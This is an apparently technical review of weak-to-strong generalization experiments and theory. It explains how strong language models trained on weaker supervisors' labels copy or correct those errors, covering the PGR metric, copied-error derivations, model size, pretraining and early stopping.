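# Where strong language models copy the errors of weak supervisors: experiments and theoretical predictions

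## How experiments count the errors a student copies

A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers often becomes more accurate than the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. The strong model repeats some of the weaker model's mistakes and avoids others. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found the effect in language models at OpenAI and named it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were interested in it because people may one day have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. Researchers can study a version of that problem now by having a weak model teach a strong one.

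How reassuring the stand-in is depends on which mistakes remain after training. A student that drops its supervisor's random slips but keeps the systematic misconceptions can still show a sizable gain in average accuracy. So the experiments need to count errors individually and to distinguish copied errors from those the strong model would have made anyway.

### Three models from one dataset

The experiments start with questions whose correct answers are known. Burns and colleagues used 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and the human preference data that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. They turned every language benchmark into a two-class task. For instance, they split a multiple-choice science question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, which the model classifies as correct or incorrect. They balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%.

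The procedure then has four steps.

1. Split the training questions into two halves, keeping related questions together. Take a small pretrained model (one that has already learned from a large body of general text) and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on the first half with the correct answers. This is the supervisor.
2. Run the supervisor on the second half, which it has not seen, and store its predictions. These are the weak labels. In two-class tasks they are usually probabilities, such as 0.8 for "correct", and not bare verdicts.
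3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct answers. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on correct answers. This is the strong ceiling.

All three models then answer the same test questions, which none of them has trained on. The split matters because a fine-tuned model labels its own training questions more accurately than new ones. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models (Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor, Llama 3 8B as student), also set aside some weak labels to decide when to stop training the student.

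The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports results on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the supervisor (GPT-2) reached 64.7%, the student (Qwen-14B) 77.9% and the strong ceiling 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, a PGR of 46%. With a better supervisor, which scored 83.8%, the student reached 88.1%. That was a gain of only 4.3 points, but PGR was still 45% because the gap between supervisor and ceiling had also shrunk. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, one of the paper's training variants left the student at 62.2% under a supervisor at 64.9%, a PGR of about −11%.

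PGR is still the standard measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to compare human researchers with AI agents on a chat-preference task. The best method that the humans tuned by hand reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97.

### Four outcomes from three numbers

PGR is a net figure, so we can learn almost nothing from it about which individual errors the student copied. In the SciQ run with GPT-2, the supervisor was wrong on 35.3% of the test set and the student on 22.1%. The PGR would be 46% whether every student error repeated a supervisor error or the student corrected all of the supervisor's mistakes and made different ones.

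Agreement is the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer, right or wrong. In a two-class task, agreement and the accuracies of student and supervisor are enough to calculate the copied-error rate, which is the share of the supervisor's test errors that the student repeats, and the new errors, which are the examples that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong.

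The derivation is short. Write $a$ for the supervisor's accuracy, $s$ for the student's and $g$ for their agreement. Let $r$ be the share of examples on which both are right and $w$ the share on which both are wrong. A two-class question has only one wrong answer, so the two models agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, and $r + w = g$. The supervisor alone is right on $a - r$ of the examples and the student alone on $s - r$. The four shares must add up to one:

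$$r + (a - r) + (s - r) + w = 1$$

Putting $w = g - r$ into this and solving gives

$$r = \frac{a + s + g - 1}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{1 + g - a - s}{2}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, and suppose student and supervisor agree on 78% of the test. Per 100 examples:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (70) | 64 | 6 new errors |
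| Supervisor wrong (30) | 16 corrected | 14 copied |

The student copies 14 of the supervisor's 30 errors, so the copied-error rate is 47%. It corrects the other 16 but makes 6 new errors, for a net gain of 10 points. The ceiling is 20 points above the supervisor, so PGR is 50%.

Readers can make two comparisons without filling in the table. Agreement minus supervisor accuracy equals copied errors minus new errors (here 78 − 70 = 14 − 6), so if agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student copies more errors than it adds. Burns and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels often produces this pattern in language tasks, chess and preference data. Agreement minus student accuracy equals copied errors minus corrected errors (78 − 80 = 14 − 16), so if agreement is lower than the student's accuracy, the student has corrected more than half of the supervisor's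 errors. Burns and colleagues saw this in only a handful of settings, all of which used an auxiliary confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for its own confident predictions.

If the student agrees with the supervisor on every example, PGR is zero, because the two have the same accuracy. But a PGR of zero doesn't imply full agreement, since the student may have corrected many of the supervisor's errors and made an equal number of new ones.

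The formulas for $r$ and $w$ apply to published figures only if all three numbers come from the same test examples. The formulas still hold for averages over several tasks, since they only add and subtract, but not for medians, which Burns and colleagues report for much of their language work. Burns and colleagues also plot agreement on just the examples that the supervisor gets wrong, which in a two-class task is the copied-error rate itself. EleutherAI scores its models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and a four-way count cannot be calculated from that score.

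Hard verdicts also hide how close two models' probabilities are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing completely. If the supervisor is just on the wrong side of the threshold and the student just on the right side, this counts as a correction, even though the student's probability barely differs from the supervisor's.

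### Why a repeated error is not yet proof of imitation

The student may not have learned all 14 copied errors in the example from its labels. A two-class task allows only one wrong answer per input, so when the student and supervisor are both wrong, they give the same answer, even if the student erred for reasons of its own.

The simplest correction is for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, comparing image classifiers with people in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), noted that any two decision makers agree to some degree by luck, and proposed a measure called error consistency to allow for it. If two models err independently, they should be right together or wrong together on a share $as + (1-a)(1-s)$ of the examples. For accuracies of 70% and 80% that is 62%. The measure divides the observed excess over this figure by the largest excess possible:

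$$\frac{0.78 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.42$$

A score of zero would mean no more overlap than expected by chance. A student with 80% accuracy whose errors were independent of the supervisor's would get about 20% of the 30 items the supervisor missed wrong, which is 6, while the actual student gets 14 of them wrong.

This baseline overstates imitation, because models do not err independently. Some questions are hard for every model, some are ambiguous, and some have a mistake in the answer key, so a supervisor and a student can both be marked wrong for a correct answer. A student and a supervisor will therefore miss many of the same examples even if neither influences the other.

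The strong ceiling is a better comparison. It is the same pretrained model as the student but has never seen a weak label, so its errors can't come from imitating the supervisor. Suppose that in the example it gets wrong 6 of the 30 items the supervisor gets wrong. This equals the chance figure for the student only by coincidence. A ceiling with 90% accuracy would miss only 3 of the 30 by chance, so the other 3 reflect shared difficulty. The student misses 14 of the 30, which leaves an excess of 8 to explain.

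Even those 8 errors may not all be imitation. Training on noisy labels can make a model somewhat worse overall, and a worse model makes more errors of every kind, including ones the supervisor also makes. In the table's other row, which covers the 70 examples the supervisor gets right, the student makes 6 errors and the ceiling makes 4 of its 10. Replacing correct labels with weak ones therefore raised the error rate by about 3 percentage points where the supervisor is right and by about 27 where it is wrong. A general decline would not be so uneven, although the examples the supervisor gets wrong may also be the ones a slightly worse student gets wrong first.

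Goel and colleagues trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 of the language tasks, with supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. They grouped the test examples by whether the supervisor was right and whether the ceiling model was right, and measured the student's accuracy in each group. The student was right on 71.9% of the examples where only the ceiling model was right, 42.2% of those where only the supervisor was right, and about 10% of those where both were wrong.

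The models' average accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much copying is left after subtracting the baseline. The supervisors scored 79.2% and the ceilings 86.3%, and Goel and colleagues put the combined knowledge of the two at 89.2%. If that last figure is the share of examples that at least one of them gets right, then both miss about 10.8%, and the ceiling shares 10.8 of the supervisor's 20.8 errors per 100 examples, or 52%. The student repeats about 90% of these shared errors and 28% of the other 10, about 12.5 in all, which gives a raw copied-error rate of 60%. By this estimate, the student's rate exceeds the ceiling's by only about 8 percentage points, so most of the errors that look copied would have occurred anyway.

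The estimate is crude because it multiplies averages from tasks of very different difficulty, and two features of the design probably lower the excess. First, the students trained with a confidence loss, which is meant to discourage imitation. Second, the ceiling model trained on the same half of the data as the supervisor, whereas Burns and colleagues used the student's half. Goel and colleagues did this so that the student's training questions would be new to both of the other models, but two models that learn from the same examples may make some of the same mistakes, which would make the baseline a little too high.

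Retraining also adds noise. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the other half of the data, again with correct answers, about 10% of predictions could flip. A student that misses an example the ceiling gets right has therefore not necessarily learned the error from its supervisor, since a ceiling trained on the other half might have missed it too. Totals are safer evidence than single examples, because random flips in both directions largely cancel in a total but not in a list of supposedly copied errors.

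The labels do affect the student, though. The strong ceiling fails on every example in the group where only the supervisor was right and in the group where both were wrong, yet the student succeeds on 42% of the first group and 10% of the second. Some of that difference may come from the questions, since those that a small model can answer are presumably easier. But much of it is what one would expect if the student copies its supervisor's answers, both right and wrong. The student's successes where the ceiling fails also mean that the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit, and that a PGR above 1 is possible.

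### Tasks with many possible answers

Counting copied errors works differently in chess because a position offers many wrong moves. Burns and colleagues trained supervisors on 50,000 puzzles and students on another 50,000, using the supervisor's single most likely move as the weak label. They scored each model on whether it found the best first move. When the supervisor is wrong, a student can repeat its move, correct it, or choose a different wrong move, and only a repeat should count as copied.

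Accuracies and agreement no longer determine the table, because two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, just as one right and one wrong answer do. If both models are wrong in different ways on a share $d$ of the test, the formula for $w$ overstates the identical errors by $d/2$. If the earlier example keeps its accuracies and agreement but the models choose different wrong moves in 4 of 100 positions, there are 12 copied errors instead of 14, and 4 new errors instead of 6. The two quick comparisons still hold. Agreement minus supervisor accuracy is still 8, which equals copied errors minus new ones.

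A wrong answer that matches the supervisor's is stronger evidence of copying when there are many wrong answers to choose from, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models from public leaderboards, which had not been paired as supervisor and student. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the one third expected from random choice. On another, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, so a baseline from one pair of models can't be assumed to hold for a stronger pair.

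Part of the reason is that nearly every model tends to give certain wrong answers, just as most chess players are drawn to a tempting capture. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore set a separate baseline for each question. To judge whether two models share more errors than expected, they measure how often two of the other 36 models in their collection, when both are wrong, give the same answer to that question. For a student in chess, the equivalent baseline is how often the strong ceiling plays the supervisor's exact wrong move.

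Theories of weak-to-strong training have to explain the errors that remain after the baseline is subtracted, and three accounts predict them in different places. In the expansion account, errors remain where mislabeled examples have too few correctly labeled neighbors. In the misfit account, which Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur developed in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the student's gain equals the part of the supervisor's predictions it fails to fit, so the errors that remain are those it can fit. Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes these as the components of error that the student can represent. In the overfitting account, errors appear late in training, as the student starts to fit the wrong labels, and they reach new examples only if that fitting extends beyond the training set.

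## Copied errors as the student and supervisor change in size

In 2023 Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with a given supervisor less often than smaller ones did, even though larger students have more capacity to fit the labels they train on. This held on the language tasks, in chess and in reward modeling, where a model learns from human preference data to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The supervisors and students all came from the GPT-4 family, so they shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, but the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

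The trend was strongest on the examples that the supervisor got wrong, so the copied-error rate fell. It also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured agreement by cross-entropy, which compares probabilities and not just verdicts, so it isn't only due to probabilities crossing 0.5. But students of every size still imitated the supervisor, and with ordinary fine-tuning they often copied more errors than they added new ones.

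Burns and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they trained these students. In the passage on agreement, they write that the students did not use early stopping, but in the appendix they write that the language-task runs lasted at most two passes through the data and stopped early, based on accuracy against held-out weak labels. Students much larger than their supervisors tend to lose accuracy late in training, so early stopping may have reduced copied errors more in the large students than in the small ones. But agreement also fell with student size in the chess and reward-modeling runs, which used no early stopping (five passes through the data for chess, one for reward modeling). Early stopping therefore can't account for the whole trend, though it may have steepened it on the language tasks.

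### Fewer copied errors, but sometimes a lower PGR

Agreement between student and supervisor fell as the student grew on the language tasks, in chess and in reward modeling, but the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) did not always rise. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer errors, and PGR rose with the size of either model. It was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. In reward modeling, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.

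PGR can fall along with agreement because the strong ceiling also changes with student size. In the made-up example below, a supervisor with 60% accuracy teaches a smaller and a larger student. For simplicity, every student and ceiling makes 4 errors on the examples the supervisor gets right. The figures are per 100 test examples.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Student accuracy | 65 | 70 |
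| Ceiling accuracy | 70 | 90 |
| PGR | 50% | 33% |
| Agreement with supervisor | 87 | 82 |
| Supervisor errors that the student repeats (of 40) | 31 | 26 |
| Supervisor errors that the ceiling also makes (of 40) | 26 | 6 |
| Student's excess over the ceiling | 5 | 20 |

The larger student is more accurate, agrees with the supervisor less and copies fewer errors. Its PGR is lower because the ceiling rose by 20 points while its accuracy rose by only 5.

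The size trend should be read alongside the last row, because the raw count of repeated errors can fall with size even if the weak labels do more damage. A large model is less likely to make a small model's mistakes on its own. In the example, weak labels cause 5 extra errors in the smaller student and 20 in the larger one. More generally, the ceiling's lead over the student equals the student's excess errors where the supervisor is wrong plus its excess errors where the supervisor is right. If that lead widens as the student grows, the weak labels are causing more errors in total.

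This seems to have happened in chess. The students' accuracy flattened as they grew while PGR fell, so the gap between their accuracy and the ceiling's must have widened. For the language tasks we can't tell, because Burns and colleagues plot how often the students agree with the supervisor but not how often the ceiling models do. So the finding that larger students have a lower raw copied-error rate doesn't establish that wrong labels influence them less.

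Agreement can also fall without a gain in accuracy, if the student makes new errors or, in chess, replaces the supervisor's wrong move with another wrong move.

Burns and colleagues got better results in chess by increasing model size in steps, a method they call bootstrapping. The weak supervisor labeled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labeled new puzzles for the next one, with two intermediate models before the final student. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks in early experiments and not at all in reward modeling. This fits the finding that PGR did not fall in those settings as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

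### Why the students are not perfect copies

Larger students might be expected to imitate their supervisors more closely. The supervisor is a fixed function that assigns a probability to each input, and training penalizes the student for departing from those probabilities. The student therefore scores best by reproducing the function exactly, errors included. A student with enough capacity can do this, and with unlimited examples no other function scores as well. Burns and colleagues accept this argument in the limit of infinite data, where directly fitting the weak labels should give perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

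Li and Cai derive a version of this for students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. Let $f$ be the correct function, $e$ the supervisor's error, and $P$ the projection that keeps only the part of a function that the student can represent. With unlimited data, the student's mean squared error is

$$\|(I-P)f\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

The first term is the part of the truth that the student can't express, and the second is the part of the supervisor's error that it inherits. Enlarging the set of functions the student can represent can only shrink the first term and increase the second. Once the student can represent every function, its error equals the supervisor's. In this model, a bigger student inherits more of the supervisor's error, the opposite of what Burns and colleagues measured.

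There are two possible reasons why a larger student might not copy a smaller supervisor's errors. Pretraining may give the larger model different features, rather than just adding functions to those of a smaller one, and the smaller model's mistakes may be harder to express in those features. Real students also train on limited data. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited, and they cite similar reports from research on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that their students reverted to their initial tendencies more often on new questions than on the questions they had trained on.

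Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out the effect of limited data in linear regression. Their supervisor and student have the same $p$ coefficients and the same training rule, so the student has no advantage in capacity. It trains until it fits $m$ weak labels exactly, and among all the solutions that do so it takes the one with the smallest coefficients. For $m$ below $p$, this solution is the supervisor's coefficient vector $\hat\beta_T$ projected onto the $m$ directions that the student's inputs span. Writing $\Pi_m$ for the projection and $\beta^*$ for the correct coefficients, the student's error is

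$$\hat\beta_S - \beta^* = \Pi_m(\hat\beta_T - \beta^*) - (I-\Pi_m)\beta^*$$

A shortage of data therefore affects the student much as a shortage of capacity does in Li and Cai's formula. It removes part of the supervisor's error and part of the truth. The student loses too much of the truth if it has too few labels, and takes on the supervisor's noise if it has too many. When $m$ reaches $p$, the student equals the supervisor, so perfect imitation doesn't need infinite data here. The values of $m$ for which the student beats the supervisor depend on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. They can form a single interval, two separate intervals or the whole range below $p$.

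A second model in the same paper gives the student more features than the supervisor. How much of the supervisor's error the student filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or student features. If labels are scarcer, adding features only reduces estimation noise. This would explain why a larger student need not copy more when the number of weak labels stays fixed, as it did for the chess students. But the model doesn't include pretraining, so we can't use it to determine whether larger language models also correct more because they know more.

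In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the unlimited-data argument in language models. They trained students to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than the text itself. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and some students were larger than their teachers. With limited data, larger students could predict real text better than the teacher did. As the data grew toward 512 billion tokens, their prediction loss rose back to about the teacher's.

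Busbridge and colleagues also fitted a formula to their runs. It gives the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a term that is always positive and shrinks to zero as student size and data grow. The formula reproduces the imitation limit, but it isn't separate evidence for it, because a formula with an always-positive term can't describe the runs in which a student beat its teacher.

The result supports the argument about the limit, but equal loss doesn't prove that the two models make the same errors. These students also learned text prediction entirely from the teacher, whereas a weak-to-strong student already has its own pretraining and sees far fewer labels. The argument is probably right about where unlimited training on weak labels leads, but it is a poor guide to the effect of student size in ordinary fine-tuning runs, which stop far short of that limit.

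### How alike the models are before training

Size is only a rough indicator of whether a student can correct its supervisor, since two models of very different sizes may still make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how similar the supervisor and the student were before the student trained on any weak labels. Their measure extends error consistency to probabilities. For each question $x$ in a dataset $D$, it takes the probability that the two models would give the same answer $o$ if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$:

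$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

It then subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result, as error consistency does. Two models that give an answer probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 now count as matching about half the time.

Across 180 training runs, students improved more where they had been less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. Goel and colleagues measure improvement relative to the student's own accuracy before training, which averaged 75.1%, about 4 points below the supervisors. A student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain and also disagrees with it more. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variance, compared with about 72% of the total variance before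 the control. The remaining association is modest but statistically significant. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) likewise derives, in a theoretical model, a gain that increases as the similarity of teacher and student decreases. Goel and colleagues say they can't show causation without a way to make a model less similar while leaving its abilities intact.

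Their students were too close in size to show whether larger students copy fewer errors. To study size and ability another way, they sorted 130 publicly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared the errors of models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, even after the adjustment for chance.

This is compatible with the result from the GPT-4 family. Burns and colleagues held the supervisor fixed and enlarged the student, which widens the gap in ability. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability as the whole group improved. If supervisors and students both become more capable, they may share more errors, and the student would then have less independent knowledge for correcting its supervisor.

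### What pretraining contributes

A larger model usually has both more capacity and more knowledge. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping the student's size fixed and varying its amount of pretraining. They used snapshots saved throughout the pretraining of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained each snapshot on 4,000 labels from a weak supervisor with about 1 billion parameters, using preference data on helpfulness and on harmlessness.

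The earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. As pretraining went on, accuracy rose above the supervisor's, then leveled off and fluctuated. The pattern was similar for both models and both datasets. Every snapshot of a model has the same number of parameters, so capacity can't explain the change, and what the student learned in pretraining must matter.

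However, Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, not copied errors, so the experiment shows when students begin to make a net gain but not whether they begin to copy fewer errors at the same time.

To find out what changes in pretraining, Yao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's internal activations. Over the first 50 snapshots, probe accuracy explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, while the ordinary evaluation loss explained 26% to 45%. The probe was the better predictor in three of the four comparisons, and the two were about equal in the fourth (OLMo on helpfulness). The probe may predict well partly because of how the students were designed. Yao and colleagues describe the student as a linear layer on top of a frozen network. If they trained only that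 layer, the probe is nearly the same as the strong ceiling, and we would expect students to do well where the ceiling is high.

Their theory treats pretraining as a good starting point. The student has to find a correct direction in a space with many dimensions. From a random start it makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. From a start close enough to the right direction, the pull toward the truth outweighs the supervisor's bias, and the student improves until it reaches a bound on its squared distance from the truth of

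$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here $\delta$ sets the size of the training steps, $G$ bounds the noise in them, $\mu$ is the strength of the pull toward the truth, and $\phi$ is the supervisor's bias. Smaller steps shrink the first term but not the second, so some of the supervisor's systematic error can remain under this guarantee, no matter how good the starting point is.

In a simulation of this model, the supervisor's direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the correct one. Students that started with a correlation of 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or 0.9 did. But the students that beat it were already closer to the correct direction before they trained on any weak labels. Their advantage came from pretraining, and the weak labels only helped them use it.

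Several results from Burns and colleagues are consistent with this. When students were given five examples with weak labels in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the small ones did poorly, but the largest matched or beat students fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way. In reward modeling, the student was first trained to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without seeing which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even measured against a ceiling that had the same extra training. In chess, some large students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model with no fine-tuning. The GPT-4 family had seen many chess games in pretraining, and in these cases the weak labels made the model worse at using what it had learned.

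Burns and colleagues point out that their students never had to learn to predict the outputs of small models in pretraining, which may be one reason they copied small models' errors imperfectly. But language models do learn in pretraining to predict what people write, including their mistakes, and larger models do it better. A large student may therefore copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than a small model's, which could weaken or reverse the tendency of larger students to copy less.

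## Training length and early stopping

The number of errors a student copies also depends on how long it trains. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that in some runs the student's accuracy rose and then fell, although the weak labels were no worse late in the run than early on. They call this overfitting to the weak labels.

In the reward-modeling runs, each student saw every example once, so it can't have overfit in the usual sense of memorizing the labels of repeated examples and doing worse on new ones. When no example is repeated, a student can get better at predicting weak labels only by learning something that also holds for new examples. Much of what it learns is the task itself, but some of it may be the supervisor's systematic errors.

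Suppose a small supervisor tends to prefer the longer of two chatbot replies. Length then predicts the weak labels even where the longer reply is worse. A student that learns to use length will match the supervisor more often on replies it has never seen, but it will also be wrong more often. EleutherAI distinguishes this overfitting to a supervisor from overfitting to individual data points, and suggests a Bayesian interpretation. The weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the pretrained student's prior favors the truth. On this view, more training on weak labels should gradually outweigh that prior.

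The language models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) memorized planted wrong answers to sums late in training but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

### The 2023 training curves

Burns and colleagues plotted true test accuracy during training for reward modeling and for some of the language tasks. When the student was not much larger than its supervisor, accuracy typically kept rising to the end. When it was much larger, accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training data).

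The runs were short by the standards of most machine learning. Models trained for one epoch in reward modeling, at most two on the language tasks and five on chess. The batch size was 220 in reward modeling and 32 in the other two settings, so even the chess students trained for only about 7,800 updates.

To measure the late decline in accuracy, Burns and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest true test accuracy. A real user could not do this ground-truth early stopping. In reward modeling, it gave a PGR about 5 percentage points higher than at the end of training. Combined with the extra training on the text of the conversations, it raised PGR to roughly 30–40%, compared with about 10% for ordinary fine-tuning.

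On the language tasks, ground-truth early stopping raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end. Weak-label early stopping, which ends training when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks, raised it by only about 5 points. For students much larger than their supervisors, weak-label early stopping fell about 15 points short of ground-truth early stopping, or about 5 points short if the students trained with the auxiliary confidence loss.

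These figures are probably somewhat too high, because measured accuracy is noisy and choosing the checkpoint with the best score favors lucky measurements. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally accurate, and each measurement has an independent error of about half a percentage point. The checkpoint with the best score will look about 0.8 points more accurate than it is. That adds 4 points to PGR if the ceiling is 20 points above the supervisor, and 8 if it is only 10 points above. Burns and colleagues expect the overstatement to be slight. Such noise can't produce a curve that rises and then steadily falls, but it could account for a good part of a 5-point gain.

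### Why weak-label early stopping misses the peak

Held-out weak labels are a good guard against memorization, since memorizing the training labels doesn't help a student on examples it hasn't seen. But they contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, so the student's agreement with them rises when it starts to copy an error, which makes them poor at preventing the student from learning the supervisor's errors.

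The made-up run below uses a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%. I chose the numbers to match the 15- and 10-point differences on the language tasks. The figures are per 100 test examples.

| Checkpoint | New errors | Copied errors | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 13 | 77 | 73 | 35% |
| Accuracy peaks | 6 | 14 | 80 | 78 | 50% |
| Agreement peaks | 5 | 17 | 78 | 82 | 40% |
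| End | 6 | 17 | 77 | 81 | 35% |

Agreement with the weak labels rises both when the student corrects an error that the supervisor doesn't make and when it copies one of the supervisor's errors, but copying lowers accuracy while correcting raises it. At the accuracy peak, the two effects on accuracy cancel out, but both still increase agreement. If the student is still copying errors at that point, agreement will keep rising after accuracy starts to fall, and early stopping based on weak labels will end the run too late.

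### Whether the late errors are the supervisor's

The 2023 curves are good evidence that accuracy falls late in training when the student is much larger than its supervisor. They don't establish that the student copies these late errors from the supervisor, because long fine-tuning might also damage what the student learned in pretraining and cause it to make mistakes of its own.

In a two-class task, agreement can separate these explanations. Let $\Delta s$ be the change in the student's accuracy between two checkpoints and $\Delta g$ the change in agreement. The formulas for copied and new errors then give

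$$\Delta\text{copied} = \frac{\Delta g - \Delta s}{2}, \qquad \Delta\text{new} = -\frac{\Delta g + \Delta s}{2}$$

If accuracy falls by 4 points and agreement rises by 4, the net loss consists entirely of copied errors. If agreement instead falls by 4, the net loss consists entirely of new errors. If agreement stays the same, half the net loss comes from copied errors and half from new ones.

Burns and colleagues report how agreement varies with model size but not how it changes during training. Their comparison of stopping rules on the language tasks gives a partial answer. Weak-label early stopping picks the checkpoint with the highest agreement. The checkpoint it picks has lower accuracy than the most accurate checkpoint and at least as much agreement, so by the formulas at least half of its additional errors must be copied. Agreement at the end of training cannot be higher than at the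 checkpoint picked by weak-label early stopping, so if accuracy has fallen further by then, at least half of that loss must be new errors.

So the late decline on language tasks probably has two parts. Errors the supervisor also made account for most, or at least half, of the larger part, which is about 10 points of PGR. Errors the supervisor did not make account for at least half of the smaller part, which is about 5 points. These estimates are rough because the published figures are medians over many runs, the held-out weak labels and the test set are different samples, and noise inflates the best accuracy. Some of the errors shared with the supervisor may also come from a general decline rather than imitation, though a general decline alone would probably not put half of the additional errors on the minority of examples that the supervisor gets wrong.

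The evidence for reward modeling is more indirect. Training for a single epoch rules out memorization, but without agreement figures for each checkpoint, we can't tell copied errors from new ones. A direct test would track throughout training how often the student repeats the supervisor's errors, and do the same for a strong ceiling model trained for just as long on correct labels.

### A theory of when the student absorbs errors

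In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analyze a student whose stopping time determines how much of its supervisor's error it copies. The student and supervisor are both two-layer networks with a fixed first layer that computes random features of the input. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these features.

The supervisor has few features and fits the correct function as well as those features allow. The student has many more features, and infinitely many in the main proofs. Its weights start at zero, and it trains in vanishingly small steps on unlimited examples labeled by the supervisor. Because it has no fixed set of examples to memorize, it can overfit only to the supervisor, much like a language model trained for one epoch.

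The student's function can be split into independent components $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each of which the student learns at its own speed $\lambda_k$. If $c_k$ is the size of component $k$ in the supervisor's function, the student's function after training for time $t$ is

$$f_t = \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right) c_k\, e_k$$

The student approaches the supervisor in every component, but much sooner in the fast ones. Early stopping therefore helps if the correct function lies in the fast components and the supervisor's errors lie in the slow ones. Medvedev and colleagues assume that the correct function has only fast components. For two types of network, they prove that most of the supervisor's error lies in slow components once the supervisor is large enough. This happens because a limited set of random features doesn't line up with the components, so the supervisor's best fit includes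 components that the correct function doesn't contain. The speed must also drop sharply between the fast and slow components, or no stopping time will separate them.

In a made-up example, the correct function has size 1 in the fast component ($\lambda = 1$) and 0 in the slow one ($\lambda = 0.01$). The supervisor's function has sizes 0.9 and 0.3, so its squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$.

| Training time | Fast component | Slow component | Student's squared error |
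|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.099 |

At time 5 the student has about a ninth of the supervisor's error, and by time 500 it has nearly all of it. But stopping early can't remove the error in the fast component, because the student learns it together with the truth. The theory therefore predicts that errors in the features the student learns fastest will appear early in training.

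Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the student can improve. If errors are scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error $L_S$ and the supervisor's error $L_W$ satisfy

$$L_S \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L_W} - \sqrt{1-L_W}\right)^2}{4} \ge \frac{3}{4}L_W^2$$

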